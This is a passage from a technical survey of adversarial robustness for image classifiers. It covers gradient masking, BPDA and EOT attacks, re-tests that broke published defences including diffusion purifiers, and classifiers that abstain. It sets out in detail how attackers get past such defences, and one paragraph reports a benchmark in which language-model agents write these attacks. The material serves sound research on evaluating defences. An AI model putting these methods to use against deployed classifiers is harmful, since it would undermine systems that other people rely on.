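A defence masks gradients if it leaves the attacker without useful gradients although adversarial perturbations still exist. For example, the four-pixel classifier from the background section could round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.02 before computing the score. A tiny change to a pixel would then have no effect on the score, so the gradient would be zero and FGSM could not use it to choose a perturbation. But the change that fooled the original classifier still works. Rounding turns x′ = (0.4686, 0.4314, 0.2686, 0.6314) into (0.46, 0.44, 0.26, 0.64), and the score falls from 0.2 to −0.12. Without rounding, it fell only to −0.051, so the defence makes the classifier more fragile even though it stops FGSM.

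Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which a defence can spoil gradients, and a remedy for each:

- A step such as rounding, or a numerical error, makes the gradient missing or wrong. The attacker runs the image through the defence as usual, but computes the gradient as if the troublesome step were a smooth function that resembles it. For rounding, that function can simply return its input. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), and in the example it recovers the correct signs (−, +, −, +).
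- Random choices inside the defence make the gradient random. The attacker averages over many of them.
- A long chain of computations makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the chain.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which hinder attacks that use the gradient, and new attacks designed to get around this defeated six of them completely and one partially. One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50% at an L∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and the new attack lowered that to 0%. When thermometer encoding was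 combined with adversarial training, accuracy fell from a reported 80% to 30%, below the 47% of ordinary adversarial training, because the encoded network had been trained against a weaker attack.

A failed standard attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers developed and tuned existing attacks against earlier defences, so they may well work badly on a new one. No number of failed attacks can establish that a defence is robust, because a single successful attack would refute the claim.

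### Warning signs

Some test results occur only when the attack is weaker than it could be, given its budget and the attacker's knowledge. The attack then needs improving, whatever the defence is.

Accuracy should fall clearly as ε grows and reach the level of guessing once ε is very large. A defence that combined many networks through an error-correcting code still had nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image a uniform grey. Accuracy should have fallen to about 10% at that budget, yet the paper proposing the defence cited the falling curve as evidence against gradient masking. A later attack cut accuracy at ε = 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 5%. The 2018 tests of MMLDA with the basic iterative method had the same problem.

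Multi-step attacks should beat one-step attacks, since they can do everything a single step can. If they don't, the multi-step attack has probably become stuck. White-box attacks should beat black-box ones, because an attacker who knows the network can also run the black-box attack. In the paper that introduced thermometer encoding, the defence combined with adversarial training failed this test, with 80% accuracy under the white-box attack but only 67% on perturbations computed for a different network. Random sampling also should not find errors that a gradient attack misses.

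Accuracy on all inputs should never rise under attack, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports 69% accuracy for a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model under an attack with a budget of 8/255, which was higher than without the attack. The paper concludes that the attack had no usable gradients. Another attack had already reduced accuracy to 42.15% with half the budget. In the comparison by Mitros and colleagues, the smoothed MC-Dropout network similarly made fewer errors on attacked images than on clean ones.

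A test of a defence can be flawed without showing any of the warning signs. Carlini and colleagues warn that there are probably completely ineffective defences that would pass every item on their checklist.

### Thirteen defences re-tested

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive attack by their own authors. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry examined whether those attacks were good enough. They chose thirteen peer-reviewed defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the field's main conferences, and took only one if two shared an idea or seemed likely to fail for the same reason. They reported on every defence they selected, not just the ones that were easiest to break.

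Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences, and the accuracy of each fell well below its published figure. For most, it fell to the level of a network without the defence. They sent their results to the teams that developed the defences, and all but one team replied and accepted that the attacks worked.

The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were simpler than the ones they replaced. Much of the effort went into choosing a loss for the attack to maximise. A good loss is consistent, meaning that a higher value always produces a stronger attack. Many of the original tests used losses without this property, so an attack could maximise the loss and still not cause an error. No single method defeated all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

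In this sample, peer review and an adaptive attack in the defence's own paper were not enough to make a robust accuracy trustworthy. The sample was not random, so it can't be used to estimate the failure rate of defences in general.

### Top-k

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) proposed Top-k, which keeps only the largest activations in a layer. They openly aimed to destroy gradients, and asked whether a network's adversarial examples could be "evasive rather than eliminated".

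Sudden changes in the set of remaining activations damage the gradients. Suppose two activations are almost equal and only one can stay. A tiny change to the image swaps them, which replaces one column of the next layer's weights with another and makes the network's output jump. The swap then disturbs the choice of activations in every later layer.

Xiao and colleagues proved that the wider a layer with random initial weights is, the smaller the input change needed to alter which activations remain. They also explained that such a network can still learn because the jumps are dense when the image changes but sparse when the weights change, so training still has usable gradients. They knew of no smooth function that could replace Top-k in a BPDA attack, and they expected the errors of any substitute to build up from layer to layer until the attack failed.

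Tramèr and colleagues attacked the released CIFAR-10 networks, which keep a tenth of the activations in each layer. They first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack found errors more or less by chance. They then plotted the loss near a clean image. It stayed roughly level, jumped, and stayed level again, all within changes of 0.1% of the input. The gradient was correct on each plateau but gave no information about the next one.

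The attack addressed this by measuring the slope of the loss over a wider area. At each of 100 steps, it combined measurements from 20,000 random perturbations of the image, with a standard deviation of 8/255.

| Top-k network (ResNet-18, L∞ budget 8/255) | Claimed accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |

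Their formula averages gradients, while their text describes estimating the slope from differences in the loss. The two methods can give different results on a jagged function. For example, a loss might fall with slope −1 but jump up by 0.03 at intervals of 0.01. The gradient is −1 wherever it exists, so its average is also −1. But the loss rises by 0.02 over each interval, so differences over longer distances would give a slope of about +2. Both methods aim to smooth out the jaggedness that the defence relies on.

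The second row of the table is more damaging, because adversarial training without Top-k keeps close to 50% accuracy at this budget. Adding Top-k therefore destroyed almost all of the robustness. The attack used in training followed the same useless gradients as the attack used in testing, so the network was never trained on effective perturbations. Xiao and colleagues also relied on perturbations transferred from a separately trained copy, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. According to Tramèr and colleagues, even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claimed accuracy below about 50%.

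### The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss

The Max-Mahalanobis centre (MMC) loss, the successor to MMLDA, pulls each image's features towards a fixed centre for its class. Tramèr and colleagues chose it to represent defences that replace the usual training loss. They expected it to be a strong candidate because it strengthened an earlier defence.

They began with the scores that the tests had fed into the softmax. The highest score was usually near 0 and the others near −200, which is about minus the squared distance between two centres (14.9² ≈ 222). With gaps that large, rounding makes the gradient of the cross-entropy vanish, as it probably did in the 2018 tests of MMLDA. Dividing all the scores by a large constant doesn't change the predicted class, so it should not help an attack, but it lowered accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. This was evidence that the original figure depended on a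 numerical fault.

The final attack ignored the softmax. Since the network chooses the class whose centre is nearest to the features g(x), the attack moved the features directly towards a wrong centre by minimising

‖g(x′) − μᵢ‖².

It did this for each wrong class and counted a success if any attempt caused an error. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at an L∞ budget of 0.031.

Tramèr and colleagues describe the original evaluation as lacking adaptive attacks, which is a little harsh because Pang and colleagues had also tried pulling features towards a wrong centre. They reported 26.6% accuracy after 50 steps, but their attack aimed at one chosen class per image, and an attacker who only wants an error can try all nine wrong classes. That probably explains much of the difference, though the number of steps may also have mattered.

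Tramèr and colleagues aimed the new attack at the network trained on clean images and gave no result for the MMC loss with adversarial training. The accuracy that Pang and colleagues reported for that combination could therefore be roughly right, though nearly all of it came from the adversarial training.

Tramèr and colleagues did not attack the MMLDA network of 2018 either. Their attack is easy to apply to it because MMLDA uses the same fixed centres, and Pang and colleagues had already defeated their own retrained MMLDA network with a targeted attack. Whichever of the two methods Mitros and colleagues used, the 45.71% they measured was most likely due to a weak attack.

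### Averaging over a defence's random choices

If a defence makes random choices t before it labels an image, its gradient differs each time. The attacker's target is the average behaviour, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · (∇ₓ f(t₁(x)) + … + ∇ₓ f(tₙ(x)))

Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks a randomised defence by averaging many measurements of the gradient. Suppose the true slope for one pixel value is 1 and the defence's randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 3. A single measurement has the correct sign 63% of the time, an average of 10 has it 85% of the time, and an average of 100 has it more than 99.9% of the time. PGD with an L∞ budget uses only the signs, so averaging lets it change far more pixel values in the right direction at each step.

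Stochastic activation pruning randomly drops activations during classification. The paper that proposed it tested it with single gradient steps. Athalye and colleagues used EOT, averaging ten gradients at each step, and fixed a numerical fault, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a perturbation size of 0.031. Another defence randomly resized and padded ImageNet photographs, and the paper proposing it described an attack over all the possible choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and cut accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

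Averaging an attack over a defence's random noise is not enough if the attack has a poor objective. One of the thirteen defences of 2020 added noise to an image and rejected it if the class scores shifted too much. The original evaluation used EOT and reported a 71.4% detection rate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its attack pushed the network towards extreme confidence, which the detector could recognise. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the attacked image's scores match those of a clean image from another class. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. When they averaged the new objective over the noise, the detector caught none. Salman and colleagues found that attacks on smoothed classifiers also depend on averaging the right quantity.

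### Diffusion-based purification

The most prominent recent case is diffusion purification, which combines randomness with a long chain of computations. It adds noise to an image, removes the noise step by step with a diffusion model, and gives the result to an ordinary classifier. Unlike denoised smoothing, most purification defences classify a single cleaned copy and have no proof of robustness.

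Defences were cleaning images with generative models before they used diffusion models to do it. PixelDefend, one of the ICLR 2018 defences, used another kind of generative model and claimed 46% accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 9%. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which became the standard diffusion version. The paper argued that DiffPure was insensitive to gradient masking, on the evidence that Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did less damage than AutoAttack. This evidence was weak because DiffPure is randomised, and Carlini and colleagues had warned in 2019 that gradient-free attacks do badly against randomised networks.

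Computing the gradient through dozens of cleaning steps takes a lot of memory (*ADBM*, 2024), so early attacks approximated it. The BPDA shortcut, which treats the cleaning step as if it did nothing, works well for blurring and JPEG compression because they hardly alter a clean image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that diffusion purifiers change even clean images substantially, so the shortcut gives poor gradients for these purifiers. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, had already questioned whether attacks designed for adversarially trained networks were suitable for purifiers.

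In *DiffBreak* (2024, published at NeurIPS 2025), Kassis, Hengartner and Yu found faults in the earlier programs meant to compute exact gradients. Some averaged over too few random draws, and some left out one of the paths by which the image affects the result. In others, rounding slightly shifted the diffusion model's time steps during the gradient computation. After correcting these faults, Kassis et al. re-tested the defences on 256 CIFAR-10 images with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

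They also counted successes differently. Earlier tests usually cleaned the attacked image once and checked the label, although another run could give a different label. Wang, Fu and colleagues had objected in *DiffHammer* (2024) that a single run underestimates the risk when an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. The table therefore gives two corrected accuracies. The stricter one counts an image as wrong if any of its cleaned copies is misclassified, and the other uses a majority vote among the copies.

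| Purifier | Earlier figure | Corrected, any copy wrong | Corrected, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 36.91% | 17.19% | 39.45% |
| GDMP | 31.05% | 7.03% | 16.8% |
| MimicDiffusion | 92.67% | 2.73% | 25.78% |

The earlier figures for DiffPure and GDMP, a purifier that also uses the original image to guide the cleaning, come from the DiffHammer tests and already use the stricter count with ten copies. The drop to the next column is therefore due to the attack, not the scoring. Under the older rule of checking a single copy, better gradients lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 62.11% to 48.05%. The strict count alone does not explain the low accuracy, because accuracy on clean images was 89.06% under the same count.

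MimicDiffusion's accuracy fell the most. It builds a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. This guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs the gradient of a gradient, which standard software omits by default. The original test therefore had almost no gradient to follow. The 92.67% is also self-reported and uses a different count from the corrected results, which use 128 copies. *TARO* (2026) describes the same mistake in the evaluation of CLIPure, a purifier that optimises each image before classifying it.

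Voting recovers some accuracy, but *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that purification removes the perturbations. When the attacker also knew the random draws, the purifiers showed little ability to clean the image, so most of their robustness came from making good attack directions hard to find. Kassis and colleagues also designed an attack that spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3%, even with a majority vote over 128 copies. The attack limits a measure of visible difference instead of the L∞ norm, so the 3% figure can't be used as an estimate of accuracy at 8/255.

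Kassis and colleagues dispute one part of the DiffHammer work, an attack that concentrates on the random draws most likely to fail. With correct gradients, this attack lowered DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy by only three more images out of 256 than plain averaging did, and it was less effective than plain averaging against GDMP.

Some newer papers routinely check for signs that an attack is too weak. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), which tests purifiers on screenshots of web pages, ran its attack for longer to see whether it had converged. Accuracy fell by another 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 for the other, so the attack on the second had stopped too early. With perturbations of up to 128/255, accuracy should be no better than guessing, but it was still 30% and 35% for the two purifiers. That test used only ten pages, so the results could reflect either guessing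 or a remaining weakness in the attack.

### Automating the re-tests

Designing an attack by hand for every defence takes expert time, which researchers have tried to reduce. AutoAttack needs no tuning, but it does not adapt to the defence. AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether a language model can adapt an attack to each defence. The model receives the defence's paper and code, acts as an agent that writes and runs programs, and must produce images that fool the defence.

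The benchmark has 51 defence implementations from real research code and 24 that experts rewrote to be easy to study. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, succeeded against 75% of the rewritten defences but only 13% of the real ones. The agent that did best on real code succeeded against 21% of those defences and 54% of the rewritten ones. Giving the agents a published attack on the same defence did not help much, so the difficulty seems to have been more in handling messy code than in finding the right idea. These results are from early 2025 and are a poor guide to what later models can do.

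The benchmark drew on 211 papers with public code, but the code for only 46 of them could be made to work after a few hours' effort on each. Many defences have probably escaped refutation because human re-testers can't easily run them.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) takes a more modest approach, using a program that checks for gradient masking before it starts attacks that need a lot of computation. Talluri reports that the check was right in 92% of the cases it flagged. This figure measures false alarms, but a user also needs to know how many masked networks the check misses.

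### What a successful attack leaves standing

A successful attack refutes the accuracy claimed for a particular network, but the idea behind the defence may still have value. Tramèr and colleagues say that they don't consider the techniques in the thirteen papers worthless, and that some versions of them may improve robustness. Kassis and colleagues still call purification promising, partly because it preserves clean accuracy better than older methods. Adversarial training is the clearest example of an idea that has lasted. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network below the claimed figure. Their attacks still succeeded on many images, which suggests that the network's gradients were sound.

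The ideas behind Top-k and MMLDA might work in some other version, but there is no robust accuracy to report for one yet. Anyone who proposes a repaired version has to test it against attacks designed for that version.

Adaptive attacks cannot refute a valid proof of robustness. Apart from a small statistical risk, the certificates of randomised smoothing rule out errors under both known and future attacks. Athalye and colleagues therefore did not attack the two ICLR 2018 defences that had proofs. The guarantee covers only images that someone has certified, as Carlini and colleagues note, and gives no proof for new ones. It also covers only changes within the certified radius. Kassis and colleagues object that larger changes can still be invisible to people, and for those changes a certified classifier needs testing with adaptive attacks as much as any other classifier does.

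Proofs also depend on correct software. Talluri cites a study by He and colleagues that found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks. Such a bug can produce a false certificate, which an attack could expose by finding a misclassified image inside the supposedly safe region.

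## Classifiers that may refuse to answer: what refusal gains and costs

A classifier that cannot label an attacked image correctly can still avoid an error by refusing to label it. In CIFAR-10 experiments published between 2019 and 2023, refusal reduced the errors of adversarially trained networks only moderately and did almost nothing for undefended ones. A theorem suggests that much larger gains would require equally large progress in ordinary robust classification, even though refusing seems easier than classifying because the classifier only has to notice that something is wrong. Refusing also has a drawback, and some attackers may try to cause refusals.

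### Three reasons to refuse

A smoothed classifier abstains when it has labelled too few noisy copies of an image to establish which label is most common under the noise. Labelling more copies usually lets it answer. A network may also refuse because its confidence in every class is low, in which case more computation does not help. A detector may refuse an image because it looks tampered with, even if the network is very confident about the label.

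Detectors of adversarial images have a poor record. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten of them and concluded that adversarial images need not have the properties researchers believed were intrinsic to them. Many of the detectors failed even when the attacker did not know a detector was in use.

In the comparison by Mitros and colleagues, some refusals came from the small sample of 55 votes and others from the network's split predictions for the image. The published abstention rates do not separate the two.

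### Choosing a threshold on clean images

Raising a confidence threshold removes wrong answers, which improves accuracy on answered inputs, but also removes right ones and lowers coverage. Kashani Motlagh and colleagues describe three usual ways to choose the threshold. A designer who knows how much harm a refusal does can minimise the total harm. Otherwise, the designer can set a minimum accuracy on answered inputs, such as 95%, and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage, such as 90%, and maximise accuracy.

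Their own method works without this requirement. It allows a threshold only if the network would have done no better than a coin toss on the images it refuses. At a 5% significance level, a threshold that refuses 100 images is allowed only if the network would have been right about at most 57 of them. By this standard, the threshold in Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 experiment was much too strict, because it removed about sixteen right answers for every six wrong ones.

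All these methods assume that later images will resemble the ones used to choose the threshold. An attacker can break that assumption by raising the network's confidence in a wrong class until the image passes the threshold. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) chose a threshold that refused at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. On clean CIFAR-10 images, this lowered the error of an undefended network from 8.3% to 7.4%. Under attack with an L∞ budget of 0.03, slightly below 8/255, the error on accepted images was 100%.

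Two detectors that used a network's features instead of its confidence did little better, with errors of 99.0% and 94.1%. Stutz and colleagues did not design their attacks for either detector, so the true errors may be even higher.

### What counts as an error

If every refusal counted as a success, a classifier that refused everything would be perfect. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, avoids this by treating clean and perturbed images differently. A refusal of a clean image is an error, while a refusal of a perturbed one is acceptable:

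robust error with rejection = share of test images x for which f(x) ≠ y, or for which f(x′) is a wrong label for some x′ within ε of x

Here f(x) ≠ y includes the case where f refuses x. The definition reduces to ordinary robust error if the classifier always answers. It is less strict if the classifier may refuse, because the attacker has to find a change that produces a wrong label, not just a refusal.

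### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr proved that a good detector contains a good classifier. Suppose a detector has a robust error with rejection of β at distance ε. A classifier that always answers can then achieve a robust error of at most β at distance ε/2, by labelling an image x̂ as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a label, return the same label.
2. If it refuses, search the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.
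3. If the detector refuses them all, guess.

This works for any image x on which the detector is robust, provided the attacker moves x by at most ε/2, to a new image x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it refuses x̂, the search will find an image that the detector accepts, because x is such an image and lies within ε/2 of x̂. The search may find another image x′ first, but x′ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector's label for x′ is also right.

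The same factor of two occurs in error-correcting codes. If a sender sends every bit three times, 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111. A receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because it takes three flips to turn one codeword into the other. The receiver can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the nearer codeword.

Nobody could run this classifier on a deep network, because the search in step 2 is intractable. Tramèr argues that its existence would still be surprising, because it uses the detector unchanged and needs no additional training images. Robustness seems to be limited more by data than by computation. Schmidt's theorem suggests this, and adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. A claim of 90% for a detector at 8/255 therefore deserves as much scepticism as a claim of 90% for a classifier at 4/255.

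When Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, the claims made for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known in 2021. Miller and colleagues, for instance, had claimed 75% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, but the best known classifier reached only 30% at that budget. Ma and Liu had claimed 96% at an L∞ budget of 4/255, and the best known classifier reached 85% at 2/255. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, not ones designed to evade them.

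The test can expose implausible claims, but passing it does not show that a claim is true. A detector by Roth and colleagues passed because its claimed 66% at 8/255 was below the 79% that the best classifier reached at 4/255, yet Tramèr and three colleagues had already defeated that detector with an adaptive attack in 2020. The argument also rests on the unproven assumption that unlimited computation at test time would not make classifiers much more robust. The theorem requires a true distance, so it does not cover attacks that replace a patch of the picture.

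The converse also holds. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that returns the classifier's label for an image only if every image within ε/2 of it has the same label, and refuses otherwise. This detector is robust at ε, but it refuses clean images that lie too close to a boundary, so its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy. A classifier with 71% robust accuracy at 8/255 would give a detector with 71% robust accuracy at 16/255 that also fails on up to 29% of clean images. Doubling the budget is a real gain, but much smaller than the gains claimed for most of the 14 detectors.

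### Refusals with a proof

Detectors had repeatedly failed, so in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) looked for one with a guarantee. Their network has an extra "abstain" class, and an image is certified if every permitted change leaves it in either the correct class or the abstain class.

Tramèr compared their certified accuracies with those of a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues at half the perturbation budget. The accuracies differ by at most two percentage points, as the theorem would suggest.

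| Detector's L∞ budget | Certified detector | Certified classifier at half that budget |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The agreement is suggestive, though Tramèr notes that the theorem is less informative here. Unlimited computation would clearly help a certified classifier, which could in principle check every image within the budget. In practice, the detector has the advantage of running efficiently, unlike the construction from Zhang's classifier. A guarantee for 32% of images at 16/255, twice the usual budget, is also notable in itself.

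Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to several abstain classes in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*. The extra classes give training more freedom in where to assign perturbed images. They also added a penalty that balances the use of these classes, because the network otherwise used only a few of them.

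A different kind of guarantee needs no perturbation budget. Montasser's (2023) thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, describes the Rejectron algorithm, which receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test examples that an attacker may have chosen freely. It trains a classifier, looks for others that agree with it on the training data but disagree on many test examples, and refuses to classify the examples on which they disagree. Rejectron can keep both its error rate and its refusal rate to roughly √(d/n), where n is the number of examples and d measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. For a modern network, d is far larger than the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, so the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The experiments in the thesis use handwritten characters.

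### Training a network to lose confidence

Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to be confident about perturbed images. Stutz and colleagues taught it to be unsure about them, so that a threshold could catch them. Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their usual labels. For the other half, an attack finds the change δ that most raises the confidence in any wrong class, and the network learns to predict a mixture:

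target = λ · (correct label) + (1 − λ) · (equal probability for every class), with λ = (1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)¹⁰

At the full budget, λ is zero and the target gives every class equal probability. Stutz and colleagues expected the network's confidence to stay low for larger changes and for other norms, neither of which were used in training. They tested this with seven attacks, most adapted to maximise confidence, and kept the worst result for each of 1,000 test images. The table gives errors on accepted CIFAR-10 images with the 1% threshold. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness, and the TRADES network had about ten times as many weights as the confidence-calibrated one.

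| Training | Clean | L∞ 0.03 | L∞ 0.06 | L2 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 7.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial | 18.3% | 59.9% | 90.3% | 98.3% |
| TRADES | 13.2% | 43.5% | 81.0% | 70.9% |
| Confidence-calibrated | 6.7% | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% |

Confidence calibration kept the clean accuracy of ordinary training and did best against the large L2 attack, but it did worse than adversarial training at the L∞ budget used in training. Its results are also less certain because it was hard to attack well. On pictures of house numbers, the most successful single run of an attack produced an error of 23.6%, while all the runs together produced 39.1%. The size of this gap suggests that further attacks would find more errors.

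The formula for λ can also make the network refuse images with very small changes. For a perturbation of 1/255, λ is about 0.25, so the network learns to give the correct class a probability of only about 32%. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023) tested the published network on images with imperceptible random noise of that size. It refused 78.6% of them, while an ordinarily trained network labelled 92.4% of such images correctly.

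### Charging more for refusing small changes

Robust error with rejection does not register this fault, because it charges nothing for refusing a perturbed image, however slight the change. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, proposed a cost that depends on the size r of the change. Refusing a clean image costs 1, as much as a wrong label, and the cost may only fall as r grows. They used two versions:

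- The step cost is 1 when r is at most α₀ε, and 0 beyond that.
- The ramp cost is (1 − r/ε)ᵗ, which declines smoothly to 0 at the full budget.

For each image, the attacker may cause either a wrong label or a penalised refusal, whichever gives the higher loss. The total robust loss is the average of these losses over all images.

Since the right cost differs between applications, Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a whole curve. For each α between 0 and 1, let s(α) be the share of images for which some change up to αε leads to a refusal or a wrong label, or some change up to ε leads to a wrong label. At α = 0 this is Tramèr's robust error with rejection, and at α = 1 it is ordinary robust error. Any cost of the permitted kind that falls from 1 to 0 gives a weighted average of the curve. For the ramp it is

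total robust loss = ∫₀¹ s(α) · t(1 − α)ᵗ⁻¹ dα,

so with t = 2, three quarters of the weight falls on changes smaller than half the budget.

Chen and colleagues' defence, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), refuses an image if a small change to it would alter the predicted label. It starts from an adversarially trained network. For each input, it runs ten steps of PGD within a radius of 0.0055 (about 1.4/255) and refuses if the predicted label changes along the way. They chose the radius so that CPR refused about 5% of correctly classified clean images.

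Suppose that a classifier refuses every image within 2/255 of a decision boundary, and that an image is 6/255 from the nearest one. An attacker allowed to change the image by up to 8/255 could make an ordinary classifier err. To make the refusing classifier err, the attacker has to move the image more than 2/255 past the boundary, which takes a change of more than 8/255. Changes of less than 4/255 do not cause a refusal. Similarly, CPR refuses within a radius of 1.4/255, so the underlying network has to be robust only up to about 6.6/255 for the combination to avoid errors at 8/255, provided that PGD never misses a nearby boundary.

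The next table gives total robust loss on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The methods in the first two rows use a confidence threshold, and every method with a threshold refuses 5% of correctly classified clean images.

| Method | 8/255, refusing perturbed images is free | 8/255, refusing changes up to 0.4/255 costs 1 | 8/255, ramp with t = 2 | 16/255, refusing perturbed images is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
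| Adversarial training | 50.0% | 50.1% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
| TRADES | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.3% | 84.9% |
| Confidence-calibrated | 72.3% | 100.0% | 98.4% | 91.2% |
| Certified detector | 53.3% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 90.5% |
| Adversarial training with CPR | 43.3% | 43.3% | 44.3% | 82.9% |
| TRADES with CPR | 42.9% | 42.9% | 43.8% | 78.1% |

CPR lowered the loss by about seven percentage points at 8/255, and it hardly ever refused an image after a tiny change. The confidence-calibrated network, by contrast, has a loss of 100% when refusals of changes up to 0.4/255 count towards the loss, so an attacker can get every image refused or mislabelled. An ordinary image file cannot store a change smaller than 1/255, but the random-noise test by Addepalli and colleagues shows that the fault persists at 1/255.

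The certified detector of Sheikholeslami and colleagues has the same loss at 8/255 under every penalty for abstaining. Its curve must therefore be almost flat from α = 0 to α = 1, so abstaining prevented almost no errors in this test.

Attacking CPR is awkward because the PGD check has no simple gradient. Chen and colleagues used BPDA to work around this and searched for wrong labels that stay the same after the check, trying every wrong class and combining several attacks. Their tests were careful, but they also designed the defence, and defences tested by their own designers have often proved weaker under later attacks. An attacker only needs an input whose wrong label survives the check's ten short steps, even if a longer search would change that label.

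### Refusing by a vote among features

Addepalli and colleagues combined adversarial training with voting. Their network adds noise to the features, whereas randomised smoothing adds it to the pixels. The feature extractor produces an average and a spread for each feature, the classifier draws 100 feature vectors from that distribution, and a small final network labels each one. The classifier returns the most frequent label, or refuses to answer if that label has too few votes. The vote adds about 2% to the computation, because only the small final network runs 100 times, but it provides no certificate of robustness.

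They set each threshold so that the correct answers lost to refusal made up at most 10% of the clean test set, a much looser limit than the 1% that Stutz and colleagues used. The table shows results under six attacks at 8/255. Adversarial weight perturbation is another variant of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights. The fifth column is calculated from the third and fourth.

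| Training | Right, without refusals | Always right | Sometimes wrong | Never wrong, but sometimes refused | Reported accuracy with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 49.1% | 44.0% | 42.0% | 14.0% | 51.2% |
| TRADES | 49.4% | 44.1% | 41.0% | 14.9% | 51.9% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 49.8% | 44.1% | 39.1% | 16.9% | 53.0% |
| Feature smoothing | 51.0% | 43.2% | 33.7% | 23.2% | 56.2% |

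The reported accuracy is the number of images the classifier always labels correctly, divided by the number it either always labels correctly or sometimes mislabels. With feature smoothing, this figure rose from 51.0% to 56.2%, while the share of all images that the classifier always labels correctly fell from 51.0% to 43.2%. Refusal prevented errors on about 15% of all images and lost correct answers on about 8%.

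All four networks label about 44% of images correctly under every attack, so the method's advantage over the others is almost entirely that it makes fewer errors. Addepalli and colleagues checked for gradient masking by averaging gradients over the random draws, and this did not make the attack stronger. They chose the thresholds on the test images, which keeps the comparison between methods fair but may slightly inflate all their results.

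### Attackers who want refusals

The attacker in each of these tests mainly aimed to cause errors. But an attacker who wants to disable a system may be satisfied with refusals, which are often easier to cause. Addepalli and colleagues found that at least one of the six attacks could get about 44% of the images refused for adversarially trained networks with a confidence threshold, 47% for feature smoothing, and 100% for the confidence-calibrated network. These figures are lower bounds because the attacks produced refusals only by accident.

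Chen and colleagues designed attacks to cause refusals. The simplest lowers the network's highest class probability, whatever the class. Another looks for an image whose label changes during CPR's check. The simplest attack was the strongest in most of their tests. With a confidence threshold, an attacker can either push confidence below it to cause a refusal or keep confidence above it to get a wrong answer accepted.

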